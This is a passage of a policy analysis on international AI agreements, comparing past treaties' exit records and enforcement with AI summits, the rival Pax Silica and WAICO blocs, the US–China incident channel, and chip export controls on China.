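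Three countries joined the land mine ban treaty in 2025 and 2026, and it had 162 members by November, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties rose to 6,929 in 2025, and more than a quarter of them were in Myanmar, which is not a member.

### How often states leave

Exits like these are uncommon. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, or about one for every 130 ratifications. An earlier count by Helfer (2005) found 1,547 exits by 2004, or one for every 21 ratifications. Much of the gap is probably because Schmidt includes only cases in which one state leaves while the others remain bound, whereas Helfer also includes routine exits, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement. By either count, exits are concentrated in a few agreements, since states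 had left only 3.5% of the 5,416 treaties Helfer examined.

The rate is similarly low for international organisations, with 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that the rate has not risen recently and that states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. A state is more likely to withdraw if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or if it is losing power relative to them, because its threat to leave will carry less weight later. Populism and nationalism did not consistently predict withdrawal. About half of the states that left later rejoined.

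When one state leaves a treaty or international organization, others usually don't follow, because most states that leave have a grievance of their own. The risk is higher when a powerful state goes first. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. Other clusters of exits came from a shared shock, as when several Axis powers left the League of Nations in the 1930s. The five exits from the mine ban treaty look more like a response to a shared shock, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine alarmed all five governments at once.

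International organisations generally survive the withdrawal of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals on average did not make an organisation more likely to die, but the exit of a founding member did. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members united or made reforms. The United States and China would each be both a founder and an economic power in any serious AI agreement, so these results don't show what the loss of either would do.

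American membership has been particularly changeable. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s and in 2018, rejoined both times, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. An AI pause would be of little use if it lapsed for five years between two American presidents.

Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while non-members did not react in the same way. When the treaty concerned security or trade, the members also ratified fewer agreements with the state on other subjects. The prospect of losing this cooperation might deter a government with a mild complaint, but probably not one that thinks superintelligence is within reach.

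### What separated success from failure

| Treaty | What outsiders lost | Was it worth keeping without them? | Could members check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Trade in the chemicals and some products | Yes, for rich countries | Mostly, through trade reports and air samples |
| Kyoto | Almost nothing | Only for governments willing to lead | Yes, through emissions reports |
| Non-Proliferation | Nuclear trade, unless suppliers made an exception | Yes, if a state's own rivals were members | At declared sites, less well at hidden ones |
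| Mine Ban | Reputation | Yes, until a member feared invasion | Weakly, often through campaigners' reports |

Montreal is the clearest success and the only treaty that did well on all three. Its members would have gained from their own cuts even if China had never joined. This made the trade limits believable, because nobody expected members to abandon them. Kyoto shows that checking compliance is not enough. Everyone could see that Canada was missing its target, but it could still leave with almost no consequences.

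The Mine Ban Treaty achieved a lot with almost no penalties, because most members had little use for mines and some were clearing them from their own farmland. For the states next to Russia, keeping the commitment became less attractive when Russia, which had not joined, became more threatening. The Non-Proliferation Treaty faces the same danger, since a member whose rival builds a bomb has a new reason to want one.

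Four treaties are too few to show how much each feature contributed. The table also leaves out an advantage Montreal had. Chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell, whereas no one has a substitute for frontier AI.

### Why the record flatters treaties

Governments mostly write and join treaties they think they can keep. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance often means only that a treaty requires little more than its members would have done anyway. Schmidt describes the strong version of this view, in which agreements are a by-product of interests and power. On that view, the armies that destroyed the 55 million mines had already stopped valuing them, and Russia and China stayed out because they still wanted mines.

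The exit figures have the same bias. A state that expects to want to leave may never join, and failed negotiations produce no treaty, so the figures count neither. Helfer notes that a withdrawal clause encourages more states to ratify and may let them accept deeper commitments, but gives each state less reason to invest in an agreement that others might quit.

Treaties are more than a by-product, though. Schmidt found that a state's relations with members and non-members did not suffer equally when it left a treaty, as they should have if exits only reflected a change in the state's interests. The five states that left the mine ban also complicate the by-product view. They had destroyed their stockpiles or cut them to a small reserve, so their old promise still constrained them after they changed their minds, because they had to build or buy new mines.

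Because of this bias, a low average exit rate is weak evidence that states would stay in an AI pause. The average comes from thousands of commitments that governments could accept without giving up much, while a pause would require the leading powers to give up something they value more than almost anything in those treaties. The few agreements that affected a state's security are a better comparison, and Russia's neighbours and North Korea left such agreements when they felt threatened.

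### Which treaty each AI agreement resembles

A pause most resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few countries could break a pause in a way that matters, each would fear a rival's secret programme, and inspectors would have to look for hidden sites as well as visit declared ones. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the strongest states least, which is why it could go 22 years without France and China, whereas a pause would restrict the United States and China most and could not go that long without either. If the United States refused, the result would look more like Kyoto, with members keeping their promises while the largest source of the danger remained outside the agreement.

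The exit clause would also need more care. Arms control treaties typically let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and the member alone judges whether they have. Three months' notice might give the others time to restart their own AI programmes, unless the departing member had already restarted in secret. The finding about declining powers is a warning for the leading country. If a long pause reduced the value of an American lead, the United States would have a growing reason to leave while its threat was still effective.

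A testing standard could resemble the Montreal Protocol if members refused to let untested models onto their markets. Developers everywhere want those customers, and members would benefit from testing the models their own citizens use even if other countries did no testing. A Chinese company could also take the tests without its government signing anything, much as Taiwan cut CFCs without being a party to the treaty. But the trade limits would let more through than Montreal's did, because people can download a model or use one running abroad, and a test of a model's dangers is less conclusive than a test for CFCs. If members didn't require testing for market access, the standard would depend on reputation, as the Mine Ban Treaty does.

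None of the four closely matches an incident hotline. The nearest is the Mine Ban Treaty, because a hotline is useful to its members even if others stay out, outsiders lose little, and members can't easily tell what someone has failed to report. An outsider could even pass on a warning without joining, as the United States paid for mine clearance without signing the ban. As with the treaty, members may abandon a hotline when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

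## Agreements on AI between governments since 2023

Governments have made about a dozen agreements on AI since 2023, but few require concessions comparable to those in the Montreal and Kyoto protocols and the two arms treaties. The agreements still show what each government is willing to sign and how quickly a government can change its position.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would study the risks together, but they did not promise to test, limit or disclose anything.

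China's presence was controversial. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, asked the government to withdraw the invitation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China took part in only some of the work. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met the leading developers and agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

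The most lasting product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second edition a year later.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed it, agreeing to work out thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They had not agreed on any thresholds when they met again in Paris nine months later. Sixteen companies also made safety pledges in Seoul, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

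### Paris and New Delhi

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement with about 60 other countries and the United States and Britain refused. The statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and it created no obligations.

The two holdouts gave different reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Adding more on governance might have won over Britain but would have pushed the United States further away. Neither country lost anything by refusing, because signing brought no benefits that could be withheld from non-signatories.

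Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, including China and the previous year's two holdouts, the United States and Britain. The declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and lists voluntary projects, such as a shared library of tools for making AI trustworthy. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it sets no rules for AI.

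### A network of institutes changes its name

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU set up a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The nine were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China created a counterpart to these institutes in February 2025 but was still not a member of the network when it changed its name that December.

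The members do more together than most signatories of the summit declarations. They have run joint exercises to see whether different institutes get the same results when they test the same AI agent in several languages. China's absence hinders this work only to a limited extent, because many Chinese models are free to download. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without China's help. However, the members can't test Chinese models that are still in development or kept private.

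The British and US institutes dropped "safety" from their names before their international network did. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Measuring what a model can do is useful both to governments that worry about catastrophe and to those that want to sell more AI, which may be why the United States stayed in the network while it turned against other groups. However, safety is no longer the members' stated common purpose.

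### The one treaty with legal duties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to apply this to companies, and national security is exempt. Each party must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights. The convention doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

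By the end of 2025 the Council of Europe's convention on AI had 17 signatories, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Its minimum participation rule is modest, requiring five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, but after more than a year the convention had still not met it. The United States signed under Joe Biden, but a country that signs without ratifying is not bound by the treaty's duties.

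Because China did not help draft the convention, it can join only by invitation after the convention takes effect. Every existing party must consent to the invitation, so any one of them could keep China out.

### The United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI, and China proposed one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution.

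In August 2025 the General Assembly, again by consensus, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel reviews evidence once a year and cannot tell governments what to do. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

The United States had stopped supporting the panel by February 2026, when the Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. American opposition did not stop the panel, which includes American and Chinese scientists, because it can read published research without either government's permission. It would need the two governments' cooperation to learn about models that companies have not released.

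International agreements on military AI have lost support over time. In February 2023, some 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call in The Hague for the responsible use of military AI. At a successor meeting in Spain three years later, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI and make its partners less dependent on China. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, lists the seven founders as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. India signed in February 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, announced that the European Commission, Germany,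 Greece and the Netherlands had joined, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

This group nearly matches the coalition that could cut off an outsider's supply of new advanced chips. The United States and the Netherlands are in it, and Taiwan, the third country such a coalition would need, takes part as an observer. China is excluded, since much of the group's purpose is to reduce reliance on China.

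Pax Silica has little to do with AI safety. Its separate AI Opportunity Statement has been signed by 35 countries, according to ITIF. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing it probably wouldn't stop a government from joining a safety agreement later, but the United States could cite the statement in objecting if one tried.

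In mid-November 2026 ten of the members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report from the Chinese service of Russia's state news agency, says they agreed to protect the materials, software, know-how and equipment that go into advanced AI, along with the ports, power supplies and communications it relies on. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that they planned five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions.

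Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed the declaration, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not. The declaration might make AI a little safer if it prevents the theft of dangerous technology, but it does nothing about the dangers of the AI that the signatories build themselves.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Under the agreement, WAICO is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI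 Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman told reporters, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China's legislature had approved the agreement on 6 November, and 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) gives the text of its decision. China was the first founder to ratify, and the organisation was still preparing to begin full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

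WAICO is more formal than Pax Silica because it rests on a treaty, but a binding treaty can still require very little. WAICO's stated priorities are joint projects and helping poorer countries develop AI. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists joint research and more equal access to the technology. Safety is among WAICO's general aims, but no published commitment would slow any Chinese developer down or subject it to inspection.

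The United States is a holdout from WAICO rather than an excluded actor, since China says it welcomes more members. Asked how the organisation would relate to the UN's work, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had always wanted AI governance to develop within the UN framework (董, 2026, *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. American membership still seems unlikely, because the United States would have to accept a body that its main rival founded and hosts.

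WAICO has more members than Pax Silica but much less computing power. According to Epoch AI, all countries other than the United States together have only 28% of the compute added since 2022. Much of what is outside China must be in Pax Silica countries, such as Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the European members.

### Countries in between

Countries in several regions have split between the two blocs. Singapore and the Philippines were the only Southeast Asian countries in Pax Silica by June, according to Asia Society (2026). Indonesia, Laos, Brunei, Vietnam and Malaysia signed up to WAICO, and TV BRICS lists Malaysia and South Africa among WAICO's founders. Four of the five original BRICS countries are in WAICO, while India is in Pax Silica.

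Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June (Kemelova 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*) and signed the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later. It is the only country to have joined both, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from the United States and China and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

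The United States has signalled that it may not let Kazakhstan stay in both the U.S. and Chinese AI frameworks, RFE/RL reports. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, August 2026) describes growing pressure to choose between them. In Kikuchi and Liu's model of competing superpowers, a smaller country joins one club or neither. Kazakhstan's decision to join both shows that the model omits an option, at least while neither bloc requires much of its members. The pressure would be easier to understand if Pax Silica began to require members to withhold technology from China, because that technology could then reach China through a country in both blocs.

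### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relied on Reuters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit leads with a more general agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese accounts also use. The specialists who assessed the visit in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

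The clearest result came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. Both governments confirmed in separate statements on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Wu reported that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Wu described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". It is still not publicly known what counts as an incident, who would take the call or how soon a government would have to make it.

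Other claims come from only one of the two governments. China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That change could cause confusion in a future agreement, since researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than today's systems. A ban on "super intelligence" might then be read as covering every chatbot or only systems that haven't been built yet.

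Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Some press reports said they were discussing "minimum guardrails" for AI. But at the summit Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he added that its harmful elements needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports these statements and notes that the Chinese ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

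The reports and the speech are compatible, because Trump rejected global rules and an understanding between two countries is not global. Such an understanding would let him restrain China without giving the EU or the UN a vote. So far, though, the guardrails have no published text, and there is no way to verify the accompanying promise to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. The incident channel is the only part of the year's AI safety diplomacy that both governments have announced and that officials could put into operation.

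### The G20 before Miami

The technology ministers of the G20, which includes China and Russia, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September and issued a statement that every member accepted, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported that the ministers endorsed principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth. Their statement also covers intellectual property, the workforce and supply chains.

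G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to*, reported from a White House briefing that the American hosts intended to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Unnamed sources in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources*, said the United States had also cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. A new safety commitment from the whole group would therefore be surprising. Any agreement in Miami is more likely to be between Trump and Xi, for example on details of the incident channel.

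### Did wide membership mean weak commitments?

| Agreement | Members | Commitment | Legally binding? | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 states and the EU, with the US and China | Study risks together | No | Recognises catastrophic risk |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 states and the EU, with the US but not China | Work out thresholds for severe risk | No | High, but not carried out by Paris |
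| Council of Europe, 2024 | 17 signatories by end of 2025, with the US but not China | Protect human rights when using AI | Yes, once in force | Risks to rights, not loss of control |
| Institute network, 2024 | 9 states and the EU, with the US but not China | Joint testing and methods | No | Practical testing |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60, with China but not the US | Principles for inclusive AI | No | Slight |
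| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members, though the US later opposed the panel | Yearly report and talks | No duties for states | Reviews evidence, civilian AI only |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90, with the US and China | Voluntary projects | No | Slight |
| Pax Silica, 2025–26 | 25 by August, including Kazakhstan, with China excluded | Secure supply chains | No | Protection from theft and disruption |
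| WAICO, 2026 | 38, including Kazakhstan, with the US a holdout | Joint projects and aid | Treaty, being ratified | A general aim |
| US–China channel, 2026 | Two | Communicate about AI incidents | No | Direct, but few details |
| G20 ministers, 2026 | All G20 members, with the US and China | Principles for innovation | No | Slight |

The agreements with the most signatories require almost nothing, as one would expect from Barrett's treaty models. The few members of the institute network do more together than the signatories of the New Delhi declaration.

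But the small agreements are weak too. Ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration and two set up the incident channel, and neither group accepted any limit on the AI it develops. In Barrett's models, a few states will restrain themselves without waiting for the rest if they gain enough from doing so. No such group has appeared for frontier AI. Governments may not think the danger is great enough to justify limits, or they may expect a rival to take advantage of their restraint. These agreements don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that having few members is not enough to produce a strong commitment.

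Weak commitments did not always attract members either. The Paris statement imposed no obligations, yet the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A government may object to what a text stands for even if signing requires nothing of it. In the Magdeburg experiment, halving the required contribution also brought in no extra members.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, while catastrophic risk faded from the declarations. The United States and China signed both, which doesn't fit the explanation that safety was traded away for signatures. Over the same period, each host chose its own theme, and the American government changed in January 2025. Under Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Council of Europe convention, and joined the network of AI safety institutes. Under Trump, it refused to sign the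 Paris declaration and voted against the UN panel. The change of government seems to have mattered more than anything in the drafting, which is a bad sign for any commitment that has to last ten years.

### Did the rival blocs keep the two leaders apart?

Trump and Xi dealt with each other despite Pax Silica, WAICO and the San Francisco Declaration. They met in Beijing five months after Pax Silica was formed and announced the incident channel two months after WAICO was formed. They met in Shenzhen three days after news of the San Francisco Declaration came out.

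Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after so many countries signed up in Shanghai. The Shanghai signing is unlikely to have prompted the talks, because the leaders had already agreed to hold them in May, two months earlier. Washington may still have had other reasons to worry about Chinese progress.

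The blocs and the channel have also had little reason to conflict so far. Pax Silica deals with minerals and chips, WAICO with development aid and joint projects, and the channel with warnings, so each government can take full part in the channel without giving up its bloc. A pause would be harder to reconcile with the blocs, because China would have to let inspectors count its chips while the United States was organising other countries to keep such technology from it. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the count would help the Americans tighten their controls.

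The United States can keep China out of its coalition and still negotiate with it directly, much as the largest group in the European Parliament helps keep the far right out of parliamentary posts but passes laws with far-right votes when that is useful. Smaller members don't have the same freedom. The United States is pressing Kazakhstan, for example, to choose a side, even though the US president met Xi three times in 2026.

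## Denying technology to an excluded power

The United States is pressing Kazakhstan to choose because technology sold to one country can end up in another. CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, struggled with the same problem for more than forty years.

### Two precedents

From 1950 the United States and its allies used CoCom to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc and, soon afterwards, China. No treaty bound the members, and each government enforced the lists itself. The Soviet bloc stayed years behind in computing. IBM began shipping its System/360 in 1965, and the bloc started making a copy in about 1972. CoCom probably caused some of the delay, since it made good machines and parts hard to buy. But Soviet cars lagged too, even though Fiat had helped build a Soviet car factory in the 1960s, so the planned economy must also have been a cause.

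Some CoCom members defected openly. In 1957 Britain dropped the committee's stricter limits on trade with China, and most other members soon did the same. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly broke the rules by supplying the Soviet navy's shipyards with computer-controlled milling machines. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

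A 2011 US law bars NASA from working directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special clearance. The law didn't cause China to build its own space station, which Chinese leaders had planned since 1992 and approved in 2010. The United States had also kept China out of the International Space Station long before the law passed. China launched the first part of its station in 2021 and finished it the following year. Exclusion didn't stop China and may have made the project more urgent, but nobody can say by how much.

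### Four years of changing chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, introduced the main controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China. A year later BIS changed the limits to cover these chips too, and said it was closing loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). It also began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that leading AI chips need.

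In its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration treated the controls as something to trade. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart exports of rare earths, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to the think tank IFP. In September, BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, but it suspended this rule for a year from 10 November. In return, China was to license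 exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China, a chip far more powerful than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed its policy on such licences from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to American users.

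The November 2026 rule instead tightened controls, targeting Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad rather than importing chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take around ten years to perform 10²⁶ training operations, so the limit should cover any site useful for training a frontier model. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

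Officials had disagreed about how strict to be with China. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### Who has to cooperate

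To cut off China's supply of chips, the United States needs the cooperation of South Korea as well as Taiwan and the Netherlands, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, so TSMC and the two Korean firms risk losing access to American tools if they ignore the rules.

Controls on chipmaking machines depend more on allied governments. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan began requiring export licences for some less advanced equipment. Some American senators still think the two countries allow too much. ABC News reports a proposal to compel both countries to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. All four suppliers take part in Pax Silica, but they have no modern equivalent of CoCom for deciding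 jointly what to withhold.

China can still get computing power in three ways, and the first is smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove what the shipments contained.

Overseas data centres are another way round the controls. The White House said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with the analyst Chris McGuire. It is too early to know whether the November rule will stop this, because data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

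### What China can make for itself

China also makes its own chips, mostly designed by Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and together they would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents in Nvidia's output. Estimates of where the memory comes from show that the main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

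| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and only 16% have Chinese HBM. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume in late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

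Demand in China exceeds this supply. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August and that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s. Software is also a problem. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

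Other forecasts sound much better for China. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect near self-sufficiency. But the 90% is a share of what Chinese customers buy, so if they can't buy foreign chips, domestic firms can reach that share while the country remains badly short of compute.

The consultancy Futurum disagrees with Epoch AI more directly. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* predicts that foreign constraints will stop holding back Chinese AI chips in 2027 or 2028. It puts Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue at $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, up from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023. That growth is impressive, but it started from a very small base. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

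### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. McGuire puts the current lag at six to eight months. The US government's testing institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like an American model released eight months earlier and concluded that the gap was growing, but an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

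Reports that compare scores instead of dates often say China has almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October.

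These figures don't necessarily contradict a steady lag in months. Suppose American models score 60%, 90% and 96% on a test at seven-month intervals, and Chinese models reach each score seven months later. The gap falls from 30 points to six, although China is still seven months behind. The lag in months matters more for a pause than the gap in scores.

The lag also varies by subject. A joint report by the Republican chairs of two committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the American trade blacklist, so exclusion did not keep it from this capability.

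### Chinese models inside the coalition

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it. The best ones, most of them Chinese, are popular abroad because they are cheap and easy to customise. The House committees found these models widely used across the American economy and examined their adoption by Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They could not say how widely, because companies can rename a model and build it into other products. The chairs want restrictions, so they had reason to stress the danger, but the models' use is indeed hard to measure.

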